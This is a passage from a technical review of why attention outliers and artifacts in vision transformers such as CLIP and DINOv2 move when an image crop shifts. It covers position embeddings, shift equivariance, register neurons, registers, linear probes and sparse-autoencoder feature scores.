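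A row of six patches is enough to show the differences. Suppose the first map has weights 0.50, 0.08, 0.13, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.08, with the bright spot on the first patch. In one changed map, the bright spot swaps places with the second patch. In another, it swaps with the sixth, which has the same weight as the second. In the last, the bright spot stays in place and the faint patches change order, giving 0.50, 0.13, 0.08, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.11.

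| Change | EMD | Cosine | KL | Rank correlation | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot moves one patch | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Bright spot moves five patches | 2.10 | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Only the faint patches change | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 1 |

Only the EMD distinguishes a short jump from a long one. Rank correlation weights the faint patches as heavily as the bright one, so it is slightly negative in the last case even though the map would look almost the same. Top-k overlap depends heavily on k. With k = 2 instead of 1, it is one half in all three cases.

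KL divergence has another drawback for outlier maps, where most patches have a weight of exactly zero. If an outlier moves to a patch that had zero weight before, the divergence is infinite, whether the new patch is adjacent to the old one or on the other side of the image.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion on real maps too. Calixto (2025), in *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, made small changes to 5,285 images and compared nine ways of explaining CLIP-B/16's output. The raw attention maps were the most stable on SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are in brightness, contrast and structure. They scored 0.877 out of 1 for the smallest changes. But on average only 15% of their 100 brightest pixels remained among the 100 brightest. Both results can hold because 100 pixels fit inside a single 16 by 16 patch. If the brightest patch changes, the overlap can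 drop to zero while most of the picture looks the same.

The EMD is a sensible way to measure how far attention moves. The share of outliers in one crop that are still outliers in the other would be a simpler and more direct test of whether a patch's own pixels make it an outlier. It needs no attention weights or rescaling, and its chance level is easy to calculate. With three outliers among CLIP-L/14's 225 shared patches, random placement would give an overlap of 1.3% on average.

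## Position embeddings, image borders and the patch grid

A model is shift equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount and changes nothing else. Vision transformers are not shift equivariant, even though their attention computation alone has a stronger version of this property.

### Attention without position information

Suppose that one shuffles the patch tokens before they enter an attention block. In matrix form, this multiplies the token matrix by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, and the output is

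$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^{\top}P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)PV = P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)P^{\top}PV = P\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V).$$

The first step holds because the softmax treats each row separately and a score's weight does not depend on its position in the row. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Reordering the input tokens therefore reorders the outputs in the same way, so attention is permutation-equivariant.

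The MLP and the layer normalization process each token separately, so they are permutation-equivariant too. Without position embeddings, if the patches are shuffled and the CLS token stays in place, the CLS token gives each patch the same weight as before and its final vector doesn't change. A vision transformer would then give the same output for a photo and for the same photo cut into its 196 patches and shuffled.

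Shifting an image by one whole patch also shuffles its patches if those that leave on one side re-enter on the other. Most work on shift equivariance uses these circular shifts because they lose no content. Under a circular one-patch shift, a model without position embeddings would score exactly zero in the test by Ro and colleagues, for both outliers and ordinary patches.

### What position embeddings and borders change

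Position embeddings break this symmetry from the first layer on. Let c be the vector that the model computes from a patch's pixels and e the position embedding of its slot. Leaving out the layer normalization, the CLS token's score for the patch in the first layer is proportional to

$$q \cdot (c + e)W_K = q \cdot cW_K + q \cdot eW_K.$$

When the crop shifts, the first term moves with the dog's ear, while the second stays in its slot. The CLS token starts out identical for every image, so its query q in the first layer is always the same, and the second term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each slot. In later layers, the two terms are harder to separate because the tokens have exchanged information.

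If a patch that enters at the image border gets a high attention score, the softmax reduces the weights of all the other patches by the same factor, and the rescaling in the shift test cancels that factor. New border content, such as a strip of grass, can therefore affect the test's scores only by first changing the other tokens, which takes at least one round of attention.

Some models use relative position encodings, which depend only on the offset between two tokens. Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, adds a learned number to each attention score according to how many rows and columns separate the two patches. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so position affects their dot product only through the difference between the two angles.

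Relative position encodings can lose shift equivariance at the image borders, which is why the literature seems to disagree about whether they preserve it. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) list Swin's encoding among the parts that break equivariance in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) write in *Alias-Free ViT* that relative encodings preserve it for shifts by whole tokens. On a grid 14 patches wide, the patches in columns 13 and 14 have an offset of 1. A circular shift by one patch moves them to columns 14 and 1, which changes the offset to −13. Two patches that stay next to each other inside the frame keep their offset.

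With a relative encoding, the border would be the only cause of change in an ordinary crop shift. A CLIP-like model with relative or rotary encoding would therefore be a good subject for the shift test, because only the strip at the edge could make its outliers jump. The model could still learn something about position from the border, though, since a patch in the top row has no patches above it.

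### One patch or one pixel

Shifts by a fraction of a patch raise another problem, which Ro and colleagues avoided by moving the crop a whole patch at a time. The patch grid stays fixed while the image slides underneath it, so each patch now contains slightly different pixels. For a diagonal shift in CLIP-B/16, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Shift by one patch (16 pixels) | Shift by one pixel |
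|---|---|---|
| Pixels within a patch | Identical in all shared patches | 31 of 256 are new, and the rest move over by one place |
| Position embedding | Different for all shared patches | Same for nearly all the content |
| New content at the border | 27 of 196 patches (14%) | 447 of 50,176 pixels (0.9%) |

A shift also affects the pixels that stay in the same patch, because the model multiplies them by different learned weights at their new positions. The token changes little on plain sky, where neighboring pixels are almost the same, but it can change considerably where a sharp edge, such as the outline of the dog's ear, crosses the patch.

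With 16-pixel patches, the effect of a shift on patch contents repeats every 16 pixels. A shift of 17 pixels cuts the image in the same places as a shift of one pixel, but moves the resulting patches over by one slot. There are therefore 16 × 16 = 256 ways to cut up the same image, and a shift of eight pixels moves the cuts as far as possible from the original grid.

Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, tested how much the choice of grid matters for tasks that label every pixel. The study ran fixed DINOv2 and DINOv3 models on four versions of each image, with the grid moved by half a patch horizontally, vertically, both or neither, then aligned the four outputs and averaged them. On a data set of street scenes, this raised DINOv3's score from 52.90 to 53.53, where 100 would mean that every predicted region matched the true one. Averaging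 over four whole-pixel shifts without the half-patch spacing gave 53.22, so about half of the gain came from averaging in general. Using 16 grids instead of four added only 0.05.

These gains are small, which suggests that the grid is not a major source of error in this task. They don't show how much the attention moved, because a model can compensate for changes in attention and still label most pixels correctly.

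### Artifacts that keep their place in the frame

The best-known evidence that position embeddings leave visible traces in the output comes from Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*. They noticed grid-like patterns in the patch tokens of several models and approximated a model's output for an image x as

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{\text{pos}}) + h(x, E_{\text{pos}}).$$

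Here f depends only on the content and moves with it, g depends only on the position embeddings and stays fixed relative to the image frame, and h depends on both.

Three observations supported this. Given an input of zeros, DINOv2 produced output patterns much like those it produced for a real photo of a cat. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings showed no such patterns. In a video, the patterns mostly kept their place in the frame while the scene changed.

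The permutation argument helps to interpret the zero-image test. If all patches have the same content and there are no position embeddings, all patch tokens are identical and stay identical through every layer. We therefore know without an experiment that any pattern in the output for a blank image must come from the position embeddings. The test also shows that these patterns resemble those on real photos, which Yang and colleagues demonstrate mainly with pictures.

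They separated the terms for each image by training two components together on 768 random crops. One assigns a feature vector to each point of the original image, so it can capture only features that move with the content. The other assigns a vector to each patch position in the crop and is the same for all crops. Halfway through training, they froze the second component and added a small network to predict what remained, with a penalty that kept its output sparse. This took up to 160 seconds per image, so they also trained a single extra transformer block to clean the features in one pass.

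They then measured how strongly the features depended on their coordinates, using a score that is zero when there is no relationship and one when it is perfect:

| Model | Raw output | Position term | Content term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| DeiT3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Position mattered much less in CLIP than in the other two models. The shift experiment also focuses on CLIP, but on a different version. The one Yang and colleagues used was trained on a different collection of images and text, then trained further on ImageNet labels.

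The role of the type of position encoding is also unclear. Yang and colleagues found artifacts in EVA02, which uses rotary encoding. However, EVA02 was trained to imitate CLIP's patch features, and its artifacts resemble CLIP's, so they may come from CLIP. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, uses the usual learned position embeddings but shows very few visible artifacts. Position embeddings therefore seem to be necessary for these patterns, but they are not enough to make them conspicuous.

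### Fixed patterns and jumping outliers

Artifacts that stay fixed in the frame appear to conflict with the results of the shift experiment, where CLIP's outliers moved much further than outliers fixed in the frame would have. An outlier that follows neither the content nor the frame belongs in the mixed term h.

Yang and colleagues found that modeling the mixed term h did little to clean up features. In a segmentation test on DINOv2, the raw output scored 65.35. Modeling the content term raised the score to 67.81, adding the position term raised it to 70.82, and adding h raised it only to 70.94. But a gain this small would be expected if h mostly contained a few outlier tokens, because correcting a handful of background patches barely changes a segmentation score.

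There is good reason to think that the two groups of researchers were mostly looking at different artifacts. Yang and colleagues saw clear patterns in the Base version of DINOv2 and noted that extreme norms don't identify them in small and Base models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the norms in this same model are narrowly distributed, with almost no tail. A model can thus have strong position patterns without many high-norm tokens in its output. (Ro and colleagues did find outliers in it, but they looked one layer before the last.)

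Results with registers support the same conclusion. Training with registers removes the extreme norms, but Yang and colleagues still saw weak artifacts in DINOv2 with registers. Cleaning up these artifacts raised the model's score from 83.64 to 84.50 in a different segmentation test on the same data set.

The relationship between a token's norm and the information it carries about its position also differs between models. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the positions of tokens in PVT, a transformer that processes the image at several resolutions. The classifier did better on tokens with higher norms. Darcet and colleagues had found the opposite in DINOv2, where high-norm tokens carried less information about their position than ordinary ones. The terms "artifact" and "outlier" therefore probably refer to more than one phenomenon.

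The fixed pattern could still cause the jumps. Suppose that the patch with the highest total score becomes the outlier, and that three patches of sky have content scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Their slots add 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, so the first patch becomes the outlier with a total of 1.3. After a one-patch shift, each patch moves to the next slot, and the new slots add 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The third patch now has the highest total, also 1.3. The outlier has jumped from one end of the sky to the other, although no slot's bonus changed and no patch's total moved by more than 0.2.

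If this is how it works, outliers could move unpredictably even though the position pattern stays fixed. No published test has settled this. The DINOv2 model without position embeddings would be a good place to start, because a crop shift changes only the border in that model. If it has outliers and they still jump, the instability does not require position embeddings.

### Designs that restore equivariance

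Several groups have redesigned vision transformers so that small shifts don't change the prediction. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) did this for Swin, its successor SwinV2, CvT (which adds convolutions, small filters applied identically across the image) and MViTv2 (which works at several resolutions).

The main idea is to let the image determine where the patch grid starts. For each possible offset, the model cuts the image into patches, computes the tokens and calculates a total that doesn't depend on token order, such as their combined energy. It keeps the offset with the highest total. If the image shifts circularly by three pixels, the selected grid shifts by three pixels, and the model gets the same tokens in a circularly shifted order.

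The same method selects the windows for Swin's attention and the groups of tokens that these models merge between stages. For relative positions, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues wrap offsets around the grid. On a grid 14 patches wide, −13 becomes 1, so two neighboring patches keep the same offset when a shift wraps one of them around to the opposite edge.

All four models then gave the same prediction for every circular shift by whole pixels. This isn't guaranteed for an ordinary crop, because new pixels enter at the border and can change which grid has the highest total. If two grids are nearly tied, a small change at the edge could switch the model from one to the other and alter every token. The model also has to compare 256 grids for a 16-pixel patch.

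Ding and colleagues used a similar method on the plain vision transformer and on Twins, which combines attention within windows with attention across the whole image. They replaced the position embeddings with a convolution that wraps around at the borders. Michaeli and Soudry started from XCiT, a transformer with an unusual form of attention, and aimed for equivariance to shifts by fractions of a pixel as well as whole pixels.

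Both groups measured consistency, the share of images for which the prediction stays the same after a random shift. Each cell of the table gives ImageNet accuracy first and then consistency under whole-pixel shifts, in percent:

| Model | Standard version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small (Ding and colleagues) | 75.5 / 86.6 | 76.4 / 100 |
| ViT-Base (Ding and colleagues) | 73.9 / 85.6 | 74.6 / 100 |
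| Twins-Base (Ding and colleagues) | 80.6 / 91.3 | 80.6 / 100 |
| XCiT-Nano (Michaeli and Soudry) | 70.4 / 83.7 | 70.5 / 99.2 |
| XCiT-Small (Michaeli and Soudry) | 82.0 / 91.4 | 81.8 / 99.5 |

In the standard versions, a small shift changed between 9% and 16% of the predictions. Random shifts lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so many of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or canceled each other out. But when Michaeli and Soudry searched for the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction, the accuracy of the standard XCiT-Small fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the redesigned model stayed at 81.3%.

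The redesigned XCiT-Small was 99.4% consistent under half-pixel shifts. A version with only adaptive grid selection was 94.0% consistent, although it was perfectly consistent under whole-pixel shifts. To reach 99.4%, Michaeli and Soudry had to filter out fine detail before each reduction in resolution and modify the layer normalization and activation functions. Training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same machine.

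The model also replaces ordinary attention with XCiT's, which compares the channels of the tokens (the individual entries of their vectors) instead of the tokens themselves. Each comparison sums a product over all positions in the image, and a circular shift changes only the order of the terms. This makes the attention weights exactly invariant, but they are weights between channels. The CLS token uses the same mechanism, so there are no weights over patches to draw as a heat map. The design stabilizes the prediction by removing the kind of attention map that was unstable in CLIP.

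Michaeli and Soudry also tested ordinary crops, where content leaves the frame, with shifts of up to six pixels. Their model was the most robust, and a plain ViT-Base lost the most accuracy. But with interpolated shifts of at most one pixel, the plain ViT did better than Swin, CvT and the standard XCiT.

These measurements provide little evidence about the one-patch shift on CLIP, because the shifts were mostly smaller than a patch and the models were trained on ImageNet labels. Adaptive grids wouldn't help in the test by Ro and colleagues, because its crops already line up with the patch grid. Of the changes described here, only those to the position encoding address what the test varies, and none of them deals with new content at the border.

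### Learning stability from shifted data

A model might also learn stable attention without any change to its design. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues studied this in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), using 3D point clouds in which each token represents a point and takes its coordinates as input. They trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer, 50,954 parameters and no position encoding to sort objects into ten categories. The training data contained 16 copies of each object, moved to different places.

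The trained model's attention maps hardly changed when an object moved. In the first layer, all points gave most of their attention to a single point, and this was often the same point of the object wherever the object was. The output of the attention block also tended to point in the opposite direction from the token to which the model added it. This suggests that the model subtracts the position of a landmark from that of every other point. If a point is at x, the landmark is at l and the whole object moves by t, then

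$$(x + t) - (l + t) = x - l,$$

so the movement cancels out. In a test with simplified models, attention with the usual addition step could learn to ignore translations and still classify shapes. Without that step, it could not.

The landmark gets heavy attention from all tokens, much like an attention sink, but it tends to stay on the same content. Training rewarded only correct categories, so stable attention was a by-product. Softmax attention can therefore be stable under shifts if stability helps with the task. The attention also held up fairly well for objects moved further than in training, although translation was harder to extrapolate than rotation or scaling.

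Shifts are harder to cancel in images than in point clouds, for two reasons. Moving a point cloud adds the same vector to every point's coordinates, so one subtraction removes the shift. When an image shifts by one patch, the content of each patch gets the position embedding of the neighboring patch, and the difference between neighboring embeddings can vary across the grid. Images also have borders, so a shift moves some content out of the frame and brings new content in, which doesn't happen with a point cloud.

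Santos-Escriche and colleagues tried several position encodings, including a rotary one and a learned relative one, on a toy data set of eight shapes with four points each. Accuracy was about the same with all of them, and the attention maps remained stable. But with only four tokens per shape and no background, there was little of the competition between similar patches that could make outliers jump in a photo.

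## How outlier tokens form, where they land and what they carry

Darcet and colleagues discovered outlier tokens while investigating why DINOv2's features worked poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects in images without labels. This was surprising because LOST worked well with features from the older DINO model, and DINOv2 did well at other tasks that need detailed local features. The likely reason was that DINOv2's maps of token norms had isolated spots with norms about ten times higher than the rest, while DINO's maps were smooth.

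In the giant DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens were outliers, or about six in an image of 256 patches. These outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training.

### Where outliers land

The resemblance between outlier patches and their neighbors comes from the image itself, because Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbors right after the model turned the pixels into tokens, before any attention. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the comparison and found outliers about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to lie in areas with little information.

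Outliers also appear in some positions more often than others, at least in DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues counted how often each position in the patch grid held an outlier, and in some positions the rate was above 20%. Outliers were more common near the border, and in the official DINOv2 model the favored positions formed vertical stripes. The stripes came from the way the official training code resized the position embeddings. For small crops, it shrank the 16 by 16 grid of embeddings to 7 by 7 without antialiasing (smoothing before shrinking), so training adjusted some columns much more than others. The stripes disappeared when antialiasing was used.

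This is good evidence that position embeddings influence which patch becomes an outlier. In a model with these stripes, a one-patch shift can move a piece of sky from a column where outliers are common to one where they are rare. But the stripes are specific to DINOv2's training code, so they can't explain the jumps in CLIP.

It is harder to explain why outliers appear more often near the border. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers, who tend to put the main object in the middle, but the same pattern would appear if outliers tended to form in the border slots whatever the image shows there. If CLIP's outliers are also more common near the border, the strip that the shift test leaves out will contain more of them than random placement would suggest.

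### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid, Efros and Gandelsman traced the high norms to a few components. They ran OpenCLIP-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded the highest patch norm after every attention block and every MLP. The norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6.

Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, its activation, from a token and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the token. In layer 6 of the Base model, fewer than ten of the 3,072 neurons had consistently large activations on the top outlier. The ones that Jiang and colleagues mapped were active at all the outlier positions in an image and almost nowhere else. They called these register neurons.

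To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues used a short algorithm:

1. Run the model on M images and list the outlier patches in each one. For OpenCLIP-B/16, these are patches with a norm above 75.
2. For every neuron in the layers before the outliers appear, average its activation over the outlier patches of each image.
3. Average the results over all images and keep the neurons with the highest scores (ten for OpenCLIP-B/16).

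If O(i) is the set of outliers in image i and a(ℓ, n, i, q) is the activation of neuron n in layer ℓ at patch q, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(\ell,n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O(i)|}\sum_{q\in O(i)} a(\ell,n,i,q).$$

The search covers only the layers up to layer 5, so the neurons it finds are highly active on the future outliers before their norms jump. But the score doesn't compare outliers with ordinary patches, so a neuron that is highly active everywhere would also get a high score. Moving the outliers provides stronger evidence.

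Jiang and colleagues chose a random patch, copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to it, and set that neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the outlier and drew heavy attention from the CLS token, while the other patches lost their high norms. The researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Copying the same large activations into random neurons didn't have this effect, so it depends on the vector that a register neuron adds, which has unusually large entries in a few of its 768 dimensions.

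DINOv2-Large behaves similarly. Its norms jump at the MLP of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons have disproportionately high activations on the top outlier.

OpenCLIP-B/16 needs its outlier tokens or a substitute that serves the same function. When Jiang and colleagues completely silenced the register neurons, the model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (matching images to category names without further training) fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, a relative drop of 22%, which the paper rounds to about 20%.

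### What happens before the norms rise

The register neurons explain how a patch gets its high norm, but not why they respond to one patch of sky rather than the next. Ma, Garg and Lucey offer a partial answer in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, where they measured attention from the patches to the CLS token. In the Large DINOv2, the background patches that later became abnormal began to attend unusually strongly to the CLS token around layer 13, and this attention reached 40% at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply only around layer 17, and the CLS token's attention to them rose around layers 18 to 20.

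To test whether the early attention causes the high norms, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention a patch could give the CLS token and spread the excess over the other tokens in proportion to their weights. The lower the limit, the lower the norms. The table shows the average norms with this attention blocked entirely:

| Model | Abnormal patches | Ordinary background |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 523 → 124 (−76%) | 54 → 49 |
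| DINOv2 giant | 478 → 53 (−89%) | 60 → 50 |
| OpenCLIP Large | 109 → 89 (−18%) | 25 → 24 |

The abnormal patches became almost ordinary in the giant DINOv2 but kept most of their norm in OpenCLIP, which is closer to the models in the shift experiment. Something else must therefore produce most of the norm in OpenCLIP.

Ma and colleagues tracked the same patches throughout, so the norms of those patches would also have fallen if the outliers had moved to other patches. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, because the average norm of the ordinary background patches fell too.

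### How a small change could move an outlier

An MLP processes each token separately. If two patches of sky had identical tokens on entering layer 6, the register neurons would respond to both in the same way, and either both or neither would become outliers. The few patches that become outliers must therefore already have tokens that differ from their neighbors'. These differences can come from slight variations in the pixels, the position embeddings, or earlier rounds of attention.

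Patches also seem to compete, since when Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink, another patch took its place. One patch can affect another only through attention.

Suppose two patches of sky start out almost equal, with one ahead by 0.05 in the direction that the register neurons respond to. If each of six layers doubled the gap, it would grow to 3.2. The neurons' activation function leaves an input of 3.2 almost unchanged but maps zero to zero, so one patch could get a large activation and the other none. Now suppose the crop shifts by one patch and the new position embeddings put the second patch ahead by 0.05. The same growth would make the second patch the outlier, although neither patch's pixels changed.

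This explanation is an inference that nobody has tested directly. It fits the finding that a one-patch shift already causes most of the movement, because the size of the initial change matters little once the order of the patches has flipped. The numbers in the example are invented, and no one has measured how such gaps grow in CLIP.

With Jiang and colleagues' method, one could test this directly by running CLIP on both crops and copying the register neurons' activations from the first crop to the same image content in the second. If the outliers then stayed on the same content, the jumps would have to depend on these neurons. The test would also show whether CLIP's prediction changes when only the outliers move.

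### Trained and test-time registers

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. They didn't consider this reuse harmful in itself, but it overwrites the patches' local information. Their registers give the model separate tokens for this purpose. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, and the four they normally used add less than 2% to the computation.

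Trained registers require training a model from scratch. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding one extra token, initially all zeros, to a finished model and moving the register neurons' activations there. They call it a test-time register. They compared the two kinds on the Large DINOv2:

| Task | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, % correct | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
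| Segmentation (ADE20K), mean overlap in % | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth estimation (NYUd), error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery with LOST, % correct | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Object outline from the attention map, mean overlap in % | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

Both kinds of register greatly improve object discovery, the task that revealed the problem. The other differences are small, and some may be due to chance, since the model with trained registers comes from a separate training run.

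The last row of the table gives a reason not to judge attention maps by how clean they look. With trained registers, the outlines overlapped less with the true objects, although the share of correctly labeled pixels rose from 87.6% to 91.4%.

When Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to OpenCLIP, zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3% for the Base model and 76.4% for the Large one, so it evidently doesn't depend on having outliers on image patches. Object discovery barely improved, from 30.8% to 30.9%. Trained registers had not helped OpenCLIP at this task either, and Darcet and colleagues found a likely reason. Outliers were clearly visible in maps of OpenCLIP's keys and queries but not in maps of its values, which LOST uses for this model. If the value matrix filters out an outlier's unusual features, heavy attention to that outlier adds little distinctive information to the CLS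 token.

Ro and colleagues didn't include a model with registers in their shift test, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. The outlier score would be of little use for a model without outlier patches, so one would have to compare whole attention maps. These maps might still be unstable, because attention on ordinary patches also moved in the original experiment. Test-time registers would allow a clean comparison, since one could test the same CLIP model with and without them. Jiang and colleagues have already located register neurons in OpenAI's original CLIP.

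### What linear probes find

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to see what information these contain. To test for global information, Darcet and colleagues picked one random token per image, either an outlier or an ordinary patch, and trained a probe to name the category of the whole image from that token alone. Two other groups ran similar tests. The figures are accuracies in percent:

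| Model and task | CLS token | Ordinary patch | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant, ImageNet (Darcet and colleagues) | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2 giant, aircraft types (Darcet and colleagues) | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| DINOv2 giant, car models (Darcet and colleagues) | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| DINOv2 giant, ImageNet (Baxevanakis and colleagues) | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP Base, ImageNet (Baxevanakis and colleagues) | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
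| DeiT3 Medium, ImageNet (Baxevanakis and colleagues) | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 Large, ImageNet (Jiang and colleagues) | 85.6 | 73.3 (central patch) | 84.5 |

The results are clearest for aircraft and cars. An outlier token from a patch of plain background often reveals which type of aircraft is in the photo. The patch alone can't reveal this, so the information must have come from elsewhere in the image.

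Local information is harder to recover from outlier tokens than from ordinary ones. In the giant DINOv2, a probe predicting a patch's position was off by an average of 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers. Reconstructing a patch's pixels also worked less well for outliers.

Jiang and colleagues used this loss of local information to reduce CLIP's errors on images with misleading text. CLIP can mistake an object for something else if the wrong name is written on it. On a set of about 1,000 such images, the written word misled CLIP 50.5% of the time. When they moved the outliers onto the patches with the text, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text in the image itself. An outlier's position can therefore affect the prediction, at least if the outlier lands on a patch that would have affected the answer.

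A probe can show that a token contains information, but not that the model uses it. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that OpenCLIP-B/16 may not need the information in its outlier tokens for zero-shot classification. Silencing the register neurons lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. With the neurons still silenced, adding one fixed key and one fixed value to every attention head restored it to 71.3%. The key and value were averages over 1,000 images, so they contained nothing specific to the input image. For this task, the outliers' useful contribution seems to be a constant that each head can attend to.

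The probe results are compatible with this experiment. CLIP's abnormal tokens are nearly identical even across images, but a similarity of 0.98 still allows a difference of about a fifth of their length. If an outlier in OpenCLIP has a norm of 109, the difference is about 22, almost as long as an ordinary token. That difference can contain information about the image, which a probe can learn to pick out. But layer normalization shrinks the outlier before the next block processes it, and the part all outliers share is still about five times as large as the part that varies.

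The global information may also be redundant. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the Large DINOv2's registers as well as its CLS token and average patch token, accuracy rose only from 86.62% to 86.74%. With the Small and Base models, it fell slightly. This would make sense if outliers and registers get much of their information from the CLS token, as Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest for outliers in DINOv2.

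### The contextual dependency score

Ro and colleagues studied the content of CLIP's tokens with sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a token v as a sum of learned directions:

$$v \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each direction d(j) is a feature, a(j) is its activation and b is a constant vector. Ro and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the last layer of each CLIP model. Each autoencoder has 32 times as many features as a token has entries, which gives 24,576 features for CLIP-B/16 and 32,768 for each Large model. Only about 30 of them are active for a typical token. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as fur or a dog's face.

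They then applied the shift test to every feature. For feature j, they took the five images that activate it most and mapped the feature's activation on the shared patches of both crops. The contextual dependency score (CDS) is the average EMD between the two maps, divided by the diagonal of the shared area:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\,M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)}{(p-s)\sqrt{2}}$$

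Here k = 5 is the number of images, and M is an activation map rescaled to sum to one.

Most features had a low CDS, but each model's distribution also had separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed a cutoff between the low scores and these peaks, at 0.14 for CLIP-B/16, 0.20 for CLIP-L/14 and 0.13 for CLIP-L/14-336px. They interpret low-CDS features as local and high-CDS features as global.

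The reference points from the shift test also apply on this scale. A single bright spot that lands at random scores about 0.37, and one that stays fixed in the frame scores 1/(p − 1) for a one-patch shift, which is 0.08 for CLIP-B/16 and less for the other two. All three cutoffs are higher than this, so a feature that responds only to a fixed position in the frame would count as local. A feature that is equally active on every patch would also count as local, because its map doesn't change. The CDS measures how far a feature moves, not how much of the image it draws on.

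The high-CDS features respond mainly to outliers. The table compares the average activation of each group on ordinary tokens and on outlier tokens:

| Model | High-CDS share of features | High-CDS activation, ordinary → outlier | Low-CDS activation, ordinary → outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 29% | 1.7 → 83.5 | 31.5 → 10.4 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 15% | 2.7 → 171.6 | 52.4 → 25.4 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 32% | 8.9 → 173.7 | 50.9 → 89.3 |

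Ro and colleagues say this matches the view that outliers collect global information. But the outliers move when the crop shifts, so any feature that is active mainly on outliers will move with them and get a high CDS, whatever it represents. The table supports the finding that outliers are unstable, but it provides little evidence of what they contain.

### Removing each group of features

The removal experiments provide more evidence about content. Ro and colleagues subtracted one group of features from every patch token and trained new probes on what remained. The classification probe used the average of the patch tokens, the segmentation probe used the patch tokens themselves, and the depth probe used the patch tokens and the unmodified CLS token.

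| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16 | high-CDS | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| CLIP-B/16 | low-CDS | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | none | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| CLIP-L/14 | high-CDS | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| CLIP-L/14 | low-CDS | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
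| CLIP-L/14-336px | none | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | high-CDS | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | low-CDS | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the high-CDS features did little harm and often helped slightly, whereas removing the low-CDS features cut the segmentation score by 38% to 55%. Ro and colleagues conclude that low-CDS features carry the local detail that segmentation and depth estimation need.

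The comparison is uneven, though, because low-CDS features account for about 95% of the autoencoder's activation on ordinary tokens in CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14. Removing that much activation would probably hurt segmentation, whichever features were removed. Removing random features with the same total activation would be a useful control.

More surprisingly, classification held up well even though so much had been removed. CLIP-L/14 lost only 2.5 percentage points. The high-CDS features on its outliers may have supplied the missing information, which would fit the earlier probe results. But the subtraction also leaves behind what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, about 18% of the variance in this model, and a probe can use that too.

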